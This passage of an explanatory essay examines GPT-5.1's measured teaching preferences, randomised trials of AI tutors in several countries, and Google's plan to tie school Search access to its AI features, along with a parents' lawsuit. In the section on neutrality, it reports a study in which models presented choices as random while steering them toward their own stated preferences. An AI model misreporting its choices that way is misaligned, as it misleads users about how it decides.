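| Adapting automatically to a visual impairment | +6.62 | Portraying Western culture as superior | −9.65 |
| Exploring unusual ideas | +5.17 | Portraying society's problems as unsolvable | −6.89 |
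| Using examples from various world regions | +5.15 | Sorting learners by cultural background | −6.85 |
| Separating facts from opinions | +5.15 | Promising technology as a universal solution | −6.53 |
| Asking "What do you notice?" | +5.07 | Classifying students by performance | −6.33 |

Only differences between utility scores matter, since adding 10 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged. A negative score therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5.1 would refuse to teach that way.

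### What the consistency shows

Preferences are transitive if someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. In a sample of 10,000 trios of scenarios, GPT-5.1's choices were circular in only 22, so 99.78% were transitive. GPT-5.1 clearly wasn't answering at random, because random answers would be transitive only about 75% of the time. Three two-way choices have eight possible outcomes, two of which are circular.

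But the design of the scenarios makes a high score easy to get. Suppose a model could tell only whether a scenario follows a principle, is neutral or goes against it, and that it always picked the better kind and chose at random between two of the same kind. It would still score about 97%, because its choices could be circular only when all three scenarios were of the same kind. Any other consistent rule, such as always preferring the shorter description, would also score close to 100%.

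The fitted utilities correctly predicted GPT-5.1's preference in 9,554 of the 10,296 pairs, or 92.79%. The figure for the coin-tossing model would be about 84% or slightly more, so GPT-5.1 probably did have preferences beyond telling good scenarios from bad ones. Autenrieth describes no test on pairs left out of the fitting, which would have been stricter. The result is still believable, because Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, held back some choices and got 94% on average for seven other models, on topics such as countries and government policies. High accuracy means that a single ranking summarises the choices well, but not that the ranking is a good one or that the model follows it outside the test.

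### Agreement and disagreement with the panel

GPT-5.1's ranking fits the experts' consensus. Two of its top five scenarios come from the seven principles about learning that the experts agreed on. GPT-5.1 also ranked classifying students by performance near the bottom. When the experts ranked four ideas of good performance, none put the achievement-oriented one first and 82% put it last.

This agreement is less impressive than it sounds because some of the bad scenarios are so crude that any model trained to avoid offence would reject them. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) warns that models may give curated answers to direct questions about values.

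Autenrieth claims, more strikingly, that the model has firm preferences where the experts are split. The emotional scenarios won 60% of their comparisons, more than any other area, while those about learning principles won 56%. But these averages include neutral scenarios and ones that go against a principle, so they don't show how strongly the model favours the principles. In an invented example, scenarios that follow a principle, neutral ones and ones that go against it might win 98%, 60% and 10% of the time in one area, and 80%, 60% and 40% in another. The first area would have the lower average, 56% against 60%, even though the model's preference for the principles is much stronger there.

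Comparing the 60% with the 5.9% is also risky. The experts were choosing between comforting a student and referring her to a person, and the study doesn't report which of those GPT-5.1 preferred. Eight experts answered that it depends, an option the model didn't have. The 17 experts could also disagree with one another, while GPT-5.1 was a single respondent. Any one expert might have looked just as decided as the model if forced to choose.

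The study's other example of a firm position is weaker. GPT-5.1's utility for false balance, or presenting a settled question as though it were open, was −6.28. On whether AI should pass on values, three of the 17 experts preferred neutrality, five preferred actively teaching values and nine considered both important. An expert who wants neutrality about values can still reject false balance about facts, so GPT-5.1's position may not conflict with any of the experts' views.

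Other studies confirm that forced choices can create firm positions. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when stating their preferences, and each model chose one of these answers between 48% and 100% of the time. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) re-examined a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that a model valued lives in some countries above others. The values became much more equal once the model could give a neutral answer. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that measured values also depend partly on how researchers word the question and label and order the options. Autenrieth balanced the order of the options but used only one wording.

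Even a mild preference could matter if many schools use the same model, though, because the model has the same tendencies in all of them. Human teachers disagree about comforting students and treat them differently, so a child is likely to meet several approaches over the years.

### From choices to teaching

A tutor that acted on GPT-5.1's ranking would often ask students what they notice. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,637 replies that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, gave to 203 students on an American university's AI course. The model gave a complete solution in 55% of replies, explained an approach in 40%, and prompted the student to reason or try something in only 2%.

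The comparison is imperfect because the model was older and smaller, and the students were working on programming assignments and often asked for code. The model's only general instruction was to be a helpful assistant, and developers can design tutors to withhold answers more often. But a school shouldn't assume that a model whose questionnaire answers favour discovery will teach that way when a student wants an answer.

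How well preferences predict behaviour seems to depend on the behaviour. When Mazeika and colleagues let models answer freely, the largest ones named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that five leading models' preferences predicted their advice on donations, but did not consistently predict how well they did tasks. Zhou and Ackerman told models that if their writing won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Blind judges chose the work written for the model's favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. In a separate comparison, where both pieces were written for the same outcome, the judges chose the one written after a direct appeal for effort 76.8% of the time.

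GPT-5.1's preferences are therefore more likely to show when a teacher asks for advice on introducing fractions than when a student asks for the answer to question 4. Neither experiment involved teaching, so this is only an educated guess.

Favouring emotional support is also different from being good at it. In *EMNLP* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 14 models playing teachers described more idealised personalities than 100 real teachers did, and the models struggled with emotionally complex situations. In *L2-Bench* (2026), language-teaching practitioners blindly compared answers by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with expert-reviewed ones. They significantly preferred the expert-reviewed answers in only one of twelve areas, the social and emotional aspects of teaching, where the preference rate was 64%. These results give the panel's sceptics some support.

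### Whom the experts speak for

Members of the panel could nominate others, which tends to bring in like-minded people. The panel and the test were both in German, and Autenrieth warns that the results may be specific to the language and to German educational traditions. The results may not represent German schools well either, since the panel ranked achievement last, while most German states sort children into different types of secondary school from about age ten, largely by performance.

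Parents and pupils might answer differently again. A student who needs certain grades to study medicine could reasonably want a tutor that focuses on exam results. The law can also rule out what experts want. Eight of them wanted AI to recognise stress and refer the student to a person, but the EU's AI Act bans most software that infers students' emotions from their faces or voices.

No comparable test covers teaching preferences in other countries, but *Teachers' Perceived Benefits and Risks of AI Across Fifty-Five Countries* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models' answers about the benefits and risks of AI with those of 278,383 surveyed teachers. The models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. When asked to answer as a teacher, most models overstated both the benefits and the risks that teachers see in AI. Together, the models' answers did not resemble those of any country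 in the survey. Vietnamese teachers were optimistic and Nordic teachers cautious, but most models gave much the same answers for both groups.

### When educators disagree

Suppose a twelve-year-old working on fractions at ten at night tells an AI tutor that she is stupid and wants to give up. The tutor could comfort her, suggest that she talk to an adult, or return to the fractions. Aligning the tutor with experts doesn't settle which it should do, because experts disagree about cases like this. LaCroix argues that the question to ask about any AI system is whether it is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to achieve that.

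The best argument for a neutral tutor is that a technology company has no special authority to decide how schools around the world should treat upset children. If a trainee teacher asks whether AI should comfort students, the model can set out both views. But it can't be neutral towards the girl herself, since even returning to the fractions means choosing not to comfort her. Models can also fail to be neutral without anyone noticing. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models to pick at random between two leisure activities for a user. Many tended to pick the activities they had said they preferred, while mostly presenting the choice as random.

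The provider could instead disclose the tutor's position, for example by telling schools that the tutor comforts students directly. Schools could then compare products, and researchers could check whether the description was true. Disclosure would do little to help the girl, who probably won't read it and can't change the tutor if she does. The provider also couldn't rely on the model's description of its values, given what Betley and colleagues found, so it would have to test actual conversations.

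Letting users choose respects the differences between students. A sixteen-year-old might have good reasons to confide in a chatbot rather than in a teacher she sees every day. But a younger child might switch off whatever she finds annoying, including a referral that would have helped her. Choice could also widen existing gaps. Autenrieth worries that students who are used to open-ended questions will benefit most from GPT-5.1's preferences. Confident students and well-informed parents would probably also use any settings the most.

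Following the school's instructions seems the best starting point. The school knows whether a counsellor is available, has legal duties to the child and must answer to her parents. In principle, models can follow such instructions, since *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that they can adopt personas with radically different preferences. But a brief instruction may not be enough. When Tao and colleagues told models which country's teachers to represent, Gemini 3 Flash's average error on the benefits of AI fell only from 0.56 to 0.50 points on a four-point scale, and Claude 4.5 Haiku's rose from 0.33 to 0.38 (both in high-reasoning mode). A school would need to test its instructions on conversations like the girl's.

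The main objection is that a school might choose chatbot comfort because it is cheaper than a counsellor, and students would have little say. Tzeng and Dignum describe combining people's conflicting values as a social choice problem that calculation alone cannot solve. Mazeika and colleagues reduced a model's political bias by training it towards the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. A school district could hold a real assembly of parents, teachers and older students to decide what its tutors should do. The provider should still keep a few rules that no school can switch off, such as referring students to a person if they talk about harming themselves. Sixteen of the 17 experts supported referring stressed students to people, at least in some contexts.

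## Chatbot tutors that answer and chatbot tutors that teach

A student stuck on fractions late at night may just want the answer, and a general-purpose chatbot will usually give it to her. These assistants are shaped partly by people's ratings, so the models learn to write what people like at the time. That works well for someone who needs a spreadsheet formula. But a student also needs to be able to solve problems on her own three weeks later, and the raters never see whether she can.

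Learning often takes effort, delay and mistakes, and a reply that requires these can be less satisfying. Students tend to remember a method better if they try to recall it before looking it up, and a wrong answer can show what they have misunderstood. According to *LearnLM* (2024), a paper from Google, developers tune AI systems "to present information by default" rather than to engage people as a human tutor would.

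### One equation, two replies

Suppose a fourteen-year-old solving 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 gets x = 9, suspects the answer is wrong and asks a chatbot.

A chatbot that answers would multiply out the bracket to get 3x − 12 = 2x + 5, subtract 2x from both sides, add 12 and give x = 17. The solution is correct and clear, and the student can copy it in ten seconds.

A chatbot that teaches might ask her to put 9 back into the equation. The left side comes to 15 and the right side to 23, so she can see for herself that something is wrong. It could then ask what the 3 outside the bracket multiplies. If she notices that she multiplied only the x, she can correct that line and finish the problem. The chatbot could then give her 5(x + 2) = 3x + 16 to solve, to see whether she makes the same mistake.

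The better reply depends on what she is trying to learn. If the equation is one step in a physics problem, five minutes on brackets may be a distraction. If nobody has shown her how to multiply out a bracket, a full worked example will probably teach her more than questions she can't answer.

### How developers make a chatbot teach

The cheapest method is a written instruction such as "do not reveal the answer". Developers' instructions normally take precedence over what the student types. The companies and schools that Google consulted wanted tutors to follow these instructions even when students tried to get round them.

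ChatGPT and Gemini mostly give answers unless students turn on a learning mode, which gives them more questions and hints. OpenAI launched ChatGPT's study mode in July 2025, and Google added Guided Learning to Gemini the following month.

Google also changed how it trains its models, starting each training conversation with an instruction that described the teaching in it. Human raters then judged how well different replies followed such instructions. Google trained a second model to predict the raters' judgements and used that model's scores to train LearnLM, a version of Gemini for teaching. The instructions had to be specific, because LearnLM learned to ignore vague ones.

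With this method, Google didn't have to settle on one definition of good teaching, which it considered impossible across so many ages, subjects and cultures. Whoever writes the instructions decides instead. That could be a teacher, but it is often an app developer whose instructions the school may never see.

To test LearnLM, Google had experienced tutors play students in 49 scenarios and had other experts judge the conversations. The experts preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o by 31%, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11% and to the Gemini model it was built from by 13%. These percentages are strengths of preference on a seven-point scale, not shares of experts. The models are now old. The method also has a basic weakness, because people who already know algebra can judge whether a tutor seems patient but can't show whether a student would learn algebra from it.

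Other tests have the same weakness. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) describes rating schemes that check whether a tutor spots mistakes, gives away answers and suggests a useful next step. In *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (2025), educators compared pairs of tutors, and one complained that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "simply gave the answers".

*StudentBench* (2026) measures learning directly. Its researchers randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and tested them before and after. AI and human tutoring led to equivalent gains on material from the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. The researchers withheld the final test from the AI tutors and told them not to speculate about its contents, so that the tutors couldn't raise scores by drilling students on the test questions.

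### An early warning from Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. During maths practice, some students used GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4. Others used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had teacher input and instructions to give hints instead of answers. A control group had no AI. All three groups then took an exam without help.

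GPT Base raised practice grades by 48%, but its users scored 17% lower than the control group on the exam. GPT Tutor raised practice grades by 127%, and its users did about as well as the control group on the exam. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) puts the exam differences at −0.19 standard deviations for GPT Base and −0.01 for GPT Tutor. A drop of 0.19 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 42nd percentile.

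GPT Tutor avoided the harm, but its users learned no more than students without AI, despite their far better practice grades. A school that looked only at practice grades would have concluded that both tools were working. The experiment can't show whether the hints or the teachers' input prevented the harm.

Most GPT Base students simply asked for the answer, and the model got it right only 51% of the time, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some of the harm may have come from students copying wrong answers. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, but that gives students even more reason to copy from them.

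### Sierra Leone

In June 2026, Google DeepMind published more encouraging results in Ghahramani's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (2026). The full report, *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and its partner Fab AI, describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 maths classes. The researchers randomly chose half the classes to use Guided Learning in half their maths lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned the lessons, wrote opening prompts, had students work in pairs on a shared device and led a discussion afterwards.

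On a test that an outside firm designed and ran, the Guided Learning classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the others (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49), enough to move a student from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2%. Students mainly sought answers in 5% of conversations.

Students who started out stronger gained more from the tutor, with the benefit growing by about 0.2 for each standard deviation in their starting level. If that relationship is linear, a student one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 and a student one standard deviation below gained about 0.06, so the students who most needed a tutor may have gained almost nothing.

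The trial also can't separate the effect of Gemini from the effects of the devices, the pair work and the new lesson structure, which only the Guided Learning classes got. Teachers in both groups had the same training. Google acknowledges that the teachers were essential to the result.

### Tennessee

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year study of 18 middle schools. In randomly chosen grades, students who were behind in maths practised on Khan Academy, a learning website, during their daily remedial sessions. Khan Academy's AI tutor, Khanmigo, gives hints instead of answers. The other grades had their usual remedial lessons, often with different practice software.

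Khan Academy with Khanmigo raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, similar to the gain from Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Students' limited engagement with Khanmigo in the second year helps explain why. Although 96% of students messaged it at least once, the typical student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Many of the others were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, clicks on suggested prompts, or replies such as "idk".

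In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but students' use of it didn't noticeably change. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen student could use the tool as a good tutor, but "most students don't use it that way". According to LA School Report, students were supposed to use another AI tutoring programme for an hour a week, but used it for about two minutes in one district and five in another.

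### Maryland

The most alarming result came in October 2026 from Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. They randomly chose half of 30 instructors at the University of Maryland to add an AI assistant to their course websites. Among sections of the same course, students with access got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower, and their participation in online course activities was 0.90 standard deviations lower. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The estimated loss for students whose parents had not been to university was more than twice that for other students.

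Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, doubts that the assistant caused the drop in grades. Only about 15% of students with access ever used it. If they accounted for the whole drop of 0.37 standard deviations, they would have lost about 2.5 standard deviations each (0.37/0.15), which is not believable. Access could also have affected students who never used the assistant, for example by suggesting that AI was acceptable and so encouraging them to use ChatGPT. But with only 30 instructors, the group with the assistant might by chance have included more of the strict graders.

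Bartanen's doubts seem justified. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the university's provost said the study had produced no clear findings. The university has put off a wider release. The study gives better evidence about defaults. The assistant gave direct answers unless an instructor switched it to a tutoring mode, and only two instructors had that mode on at the end of term.

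### Why the results differ

| | Turkey | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default behaviour | Answers or hints, depending on the group | Hints | Hints | Answers |
| Who started the conversation | Students, during set practice | Teachers, as part of the lesson | Mostly students | Students |
| Actual use | Mostly requests for answers, with GPT Base | About 15 hours in total | Occasional | Very little |
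| Outcome measured | Exam without AI | Outside firm's maths test | District's maths test | Instructors' final grades |
| Effect (standard deviations) | −0.19 with answers, −0.01 with hints | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.37 |

The effects in the last row are not directly comparable. Final grades depend on how strictly each instructor marks, and many of the Tennessee students without Khanmigo had other practice software, which made a benefit from Khanmigo harder to detect.

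Still, the table suggests that a tutor's design matters less than whether someone gets students to use it. Khanmigo and Guided Learning both gave hints, but in Sierra Leone the conversation was part of the lesson, while in Tennessee stuck students usually had to decide to ask for help.

Other studies also suggest that teachers make a difference. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found that when instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, students gained 0.32 standard deviations (0.06 to 0.59), mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes an Arizona district where teachers assigned problems on an AI maths site called Goblins. The half of the 6,000 students who solved at least two problems a week did better on the year-end test, but they may have been more motivated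 to begin with.

Human supervision can also mean checking what the AI writes. In a British trial reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors reviewed LearnLM's messages before students saw them and approved the vast majority unchanged. Oreopoulos and Low note that students did at least as well as with human tutors alone, but that the platform presented the tutor as human. A student could reasonably object to that even if she learned more.

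### Whose interest each choice serves

Giving a student the answer helps her finish her homework, but hints better prepare her for the exam, as long as she doesn't give up first. Exam preparation shouldn't always take priority over finishing, since at ten at night she may learn more from sleep than from another half-hour of algebra.

Teachers have a strong interest in chatbots that give hints, because homework full of a chatbot's answers doesn't show what the class has understood. Parents may want better grades, fewer arguments about homework, or to read the conversations, which a sixteen-year-old might prefer to keep private.

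If a company's tutor withholds answers, students may switch to a rival, but schools may be more willing to pay for it. Companies can measure usage every day, whereas evidence of learning takes months. In the Sierra Leone report, Google wrote that the high engagement carried "just as much promise" as the higher test scores. This is understandable because few students use most educational software. But high engagement can be misleading, as GPT Base's users practised successfully while learning less.

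Useful help can also look like a failure to a company that counts completed exercises. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, a trial with more than 6,000 students in the same Tennessee district, students with AI support worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but answered a larger share of them correctly.

Khan Academy has redesigned its site so that Khanmigo starts automatically during practice, because students weren't asking for help. The change could help students who are too shy to ask or don't know what to ask. It will also increase the number of conversations whether or not anyone learns more, so Khan Academy should judge the change by what students can do afterwards without the tutor.

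### The off switch

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's study mode, students could turn it off mid-conversation and get the answer when they were most tempted to give up. A school can buy a tutor whose teaching mode students can't turn off, but they can still open another chatbot in a new tab. This restriction therefore works best when a teacher is in the room, or when students know they will soon have to do similar problems alone.

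Some people object that withholding answers is paternalistic. The student has asked a clear question and may be better able than the software to judge whether she needs a hint. She may understand the method and only want to check her result, or she may have a job and two other assignments due. An adult who pays for a chatbot has an especially strong claim to decide how it helps her.

There is some evidence for this view. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students a textbook to prepare for an exam and paid them for good results. Some also had an AI tutor from the start, and others could use it only after reading alone for a while. Students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to wait, according to *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*.

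But these students were adults with money at stake, and the restriction was on when they could use the tutor, not on whether it gave answers. The Turkish teenagers with free access to answers learned less, and they had little reason to notice because their practice grades had gone up. Teachers regularly withhold answers to help students learn, and few people consider that insulting.

The objection is still a good reason not to withhold answers indefinitely. A tutor could show the full solution after two honest attempts and then set a similar problem. For young children, the teacher should decide when the answer appears. Older students could decide this themselves, preferably before they start work. A student who locks the answers to Wednesday's homework on Sunday is making her own decision, even if she regrets it on Wednesday.

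### What the law requires of a tutor

There is little law on whether a chatbot must teach. American courts have generally refused to hear claims of "educational malpractice" against schools, partly because it is hard to say how much a student would have learned from better teaching. A student who failed an exam after a chatbot had done her homework all year would probably face the same problem if she sued its maker.

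Legal duties to children mostly concern their data and safety. In the United States, COPPA's consent rules cover chatbot tutors for young children, and a child may tell a chatbot far more than she would enter in a form. Under the UK's children's code, online services that children are likely to use should prioritize the child's best interests when designing how they handle personal data. California's law on companion chatbots deals mainly with self-harm, sexual content and users who mistake the chatbot for a person. A chatbot tutor could comply with all three and still give a child the answer to every question.

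The law is stricter about advertising. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims, and companies need evidence for factual claims before making them. In 2016, the maker of the Lumosity brain-training games paid $2 million to settle charges that it had claimed, without adequate evidence, that the games improved performance at school and work.

Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning* refers to the "positive profound effect AI can have on learning", which is probably too vague to count as a factual claim. The Sierra Leone report is more specific and equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. That comparison reasonably describes the trial. But the trial wouldn't support Google if it told parents that a child would gain a year by using Gemini at home, because teachers ran the lessons.

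In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, the organisation's founder, also emphasises a favourable number from the Tennessee trial, a gain of 0.14 standard deviations. This is the estimated effect of a full year of participation in the second year, when results were better. The equivalent figure for both years together is 0.09. Neither figure isolates the effect of Khanmigo, because the students also had Khan Academy's ordinary exercises.

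US law also requires schools to choose programmes with evidence of effectiveness when they spend certain federal school-improvement funds. The top tier of evidence requires at least one well-designed experiment with a statistically significant benefit. The Tennessee trial might put Khan Academy with Khanmigo in that tier, even though most students in the trial rarely used the chatbot.

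## Google's tying of school search to AI features

Schools can usually turn down a chatbot tutor by not buying it. Google plans to make refusal harder from early 2027 by removing Google Search from students' accounts if their school rejects all of Google's AI for them. The values at stake in this dispute are in the settings and terms that come with Google's chatbot, so testing the chatbot would not reveal them.

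### From two moratoriums to a lawsuit

Google's earlier default favoured adoption of Gemini. In its release notes for the Gemini tab in Google Classroom, the website where teachers set and collect work, Google described access as "On by default for teachers and students of all ages".

In September 2026, New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest US school districts, announced one-year moratoriums on students' use of generative AI, according to ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026). Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026) reported that New York's moratorium covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's covers all students. Both districts continued to rely on Google Search for student research. Los Angeles had switched off AI Mode, a chatbot inside Search, on student devices at the start of the school year.

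On 3 November, Google's head of education announced new controls in *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026). *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the main change, which is that Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search will be "entirely off" for K-12 student accounts until a school's administrators turn them on. K-12 covers kindergarten to the end of high school, roughly ages 5 to 18.

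Phillips told The New York Times that a search engine was on the list because "Search and AI are deeply integrated", according to *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* (Rojas, 2026). He said that students at a school that bans AI tools "will not have access to Search". They will instead see a message that it isn't available.

On 11 November, students, teachers and parents protested across the street from a Google office in Chicago, according to Education Week's *Google Faces Lawsuit From Parents Over AI in Schools* (2026). That month the Los Angeles school district disabled AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in search results, on school-issued devices. Its chief information officer, Jack Kelanic, told a school board committee that the district was not bound to Google's products. Three Democratic members of Congress, Greg Casar, Becca Balint and Pramila Jayapal,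 asked the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Google. On 1 December, parents from eight states sued the company in federal court in Marshall, Texas.

### What a school can turn off

Google said that administrators could manage Gemini, Gemini Notebook and Search as separate settings, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue Google to Block Gemini in School Education Products*. A school could therefore refuse the Gemini app and keep Search, but it would have to accept the AI inside Search. Before Google's statement, an Education Week photo caption described a broader tie, in which schools had to enable Gemini as well as AI Overviews to keep Search.

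Schools would get some choice about the form of the AI in Search. A report quoted in *Google Ties Search in Schools to Gemini* (Tsai, 2026) describes two options. One resembles the public version of Search, with AI Overviews and AI chat. The other uses Guided Learning, a mode that gives hints, which Google tested in Sierra Leone. Google planned to start a pilot of Guided Learning in Search at selected American schools in November.

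Chromebooks, Google Docs and Classroom itself are not on the list of products that Google will switch off. The policy also applies only to accounts that schools manage, so a student can still search Google on a phone.

Google says AI is "deeply integrated" into Search and can't be taken out, but Los Angeles has switched off chat and generated summaries, the features districts want to keep away from students. Google's claim could still be true if it means the machine learning that interprets queries and ranks results, but the districts haven't objected to that. Google may have good reasons not to maintain a separate version for schools, such as cost or a future design in which the summaries are harder to remove. Those would be business reasons, though, and "deeply integrated" makes the decision sound like a technical fact. The Alphabet Workers Union, which represents some of the company's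 employees, has petitioned executives to let schools disable the AI features and keep the rest of Search.

### Values in a default and a condition

Gemini could give the same answers in a district that wanted it and in one that accepted it to keep Search, so testing its outputs would not reveal the difference. The values are embedded in the default, which applies if a school does nothing, and in the condition that a school must accept Gemini to keep Search.

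The new default is better for schools because the product stays off until someone decides to turn it on. Under the old default, an administrator who never opened the settings page had in effect chosen it for every child. Defaults tend to stick, as they did with the University of Maryland's AI assistant.

Tying search to AI features can lead a school district to accept features it considers harmful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a district values Google Search without AI at 10 points and thinks the AI features would do 3 points of harm. Another search engine is worth 8 points, but switching would lose 2 of those points. The district would keep Google with the AI features, because that leaves it with 7 points and switching leaves it with 6.

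| Option | Value to the district |
|---|---|
| Google Search without AI | 10 |
| Google Search with AI | 7 (10 − 3) |
| Another search engine | 6 (8 − 2) |

Google's policy removes the first option, so the district accepts the AI. It would accept any harm below 4 points, the difference in quality between the search engines (2) plus the burden of switching (2). Google could then count the district among the schools that turned its AI on, although the district considers the AI harmful. Adoption figures gathered under such a policy are therefore poor evidence that schools want the product.

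### What it costs to refuse

Google is the main supplier of classroom technology in the United States. According to the parents' complaint, about 80% of American schools use Chromebooks, and about 35 million American children use Google's education products. An earlier complaint, from 2025, put the share of schools using Google's suite of apps at nearly 70%, according to PogoWasRight. These are plaintiffs' figures and they measure different things; ABC News, for example, gives the 80% as a share of classrooms. However, they all suggest that Google's products are widespread in schools. *‘America’s youth are now nothing more than a business opportunity’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Chromebooks already made up more than half of student devices by 2017.

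None of these figures measures how hard it would be to replace Google Search. Replacing 50,000 Chromebooks at $300 each would cost a district $15 million, but a district that loses only Search can keep its laptops and use another search engine. The district would first have to check the alternative's AI features, privacy practices and compatibility with school systems, as Ross points out in *How Will Google's New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?* (2026). The alternative might have AI summaries too.

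Google's market share affects districts' bargaining power. A district whose laptops, email, documents and assignments all come from Google will hesitate to risk a dispute with it. The district also can't threaten to stop paying for the basic suite, because Google gives it to public schools free, according to Government Technology. But education accounts for about 60% of the worldwide Chromebook market, so Google also needs schools. Los Angeles can use that as leverage far more easily than a rural district with 800 pupils.

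The people affected want different things:

- Google saves money by maintaining one version of Search, and gains if children grow up using Gemini. The parents allege that this is a deliberate "gateway strategy". The commercial benefit is obvious enough, but the intent still has to be proved.
- Districts want to set their own rules on AI without having to rebuild lessons and web filters. Some will be glad to have the AI.
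- Teachers need a search engine that works in class. They would also have to deal with the results of a bad one, whichever company made it.
- Parents disagree about AI, and neither Google's policy nor the moratoriums give an individual parent a say.
- Pupils whose only computer is a school Chromebook have the most to lose if a district refuses, since the others can search Google at home.

Google says its critics have misread the policy. In a social media post quoted by Rogelberg, the company called the change "more choice, not less". After the suit, it said its tools are "designed to support classroom learning—not maximize screen time or engagement", and that schools can manage access, set digital curfews and combat distractions. These controls are useful, and the off-by-default setting supports Google's case. But a curfew only limits when students can use Search, so it doesn't help a district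 that objects to the content of Search. The evidence Google cites for learning comes from teacher-led lessons using Guided Learning, so it offers little support for AI Overviews.

### What the parents allege

*Parents in Eight States Sue Google to Remove Gemini From School Products* (Faisal, 2026) describes a 146-page complaint against Google, its parent company Alphabet and its AI unit DeepMind. Eight parents are suing on behalf of themselves and 11 children, and they want to represent a much larger class of families. They want the court to order Google to remove access to Gemini in its education products, and they are not asking for money.

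They list 11 alternatives in case the court won't go that far. One is to keep Gemini off by default and require verifiable parental consent to turn it on. Google has already promised to keep it off by default, but lets administrators decide whether to turn it on. Others would let schools turn off the AI features in Search, or forbid Google from making access to Search conditional on accepting AI.

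Google's plan to tie school search to AI features is documented, and a Google executive confirmed it, but the harms are allegations. According to EconoTimes, the parents say that Gemini lets students use it in place of their own thinking, steers children towards a chatbot for psychological help and lacks safeguards for those at risk of self-harm. They cite falling test scores in Boston, Denver and New York City after schools enabled or promoted Google's AI tools. This is weak evidence because scores can fall for many reasons, and testing the claim would require a comparison with similar districts that didn't use the tools. The parents also cite a rise in the share of students who used AI for homework, from 48% in May 2025 to 62% that December, but those students could have used any company's chatbot.

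The parents also argue that Google has built its AI so deeply into its products that schools can't reliably switch it off. This argument is close to Google's own position. It helps the parents show that schools lack control, but it makes their narrower requests, such as an off switch, look harder to carry out.

### What they would have to prove

The complaint has ten counts. The table covers the main ones that Faisal reports. The requirements are simplified, and some differ between states.

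| Claim | What the parents must show | A likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Violation of parents' due process rights (Section 1983) | Google used state authority to violate a constitutional right | Google is a private company |
| Defective design | The design was unreasonably dangerous and caused injury | Courts disagree about whether software is a "product" |
| Failure to warn | Google knew or should have known of a risk, and a proper warning would have prevented harm | Schools, not parents, chose the tools |
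| Negligence | Google failed to take reasonable care and so injured the children | Lost learning is hard to trace to one cause |
| Invasion of privacy | Usually, a deliberate and highly offensive intrusion | Schools may have agreed to the data collection |
| California's companion chatbot law | Gemini is a companion chatbot, and Google broke the law's safety or disclosure rules | The law exempts some productivity tools |
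| Texas deceptive trade practices law (Texas students only) | A consumer relied on a deceptive act and suffered for it | The law protects buyers, and the basic suite is free |

The due process claim is the most ambitious. Courts have long recognised a parent's right to direct a child's upbringing, but they have generally not let parents use it to dictate what a public school teaches. A private company can be liable under Section 1983 if, for example, it acts jointly with a public body. The parents could argue that Google reaches their children through the schools' power to require attendance and set work. But their lawyers also accuse Google of coercing the schools, which makes it harder to argue that the two acted jointly.

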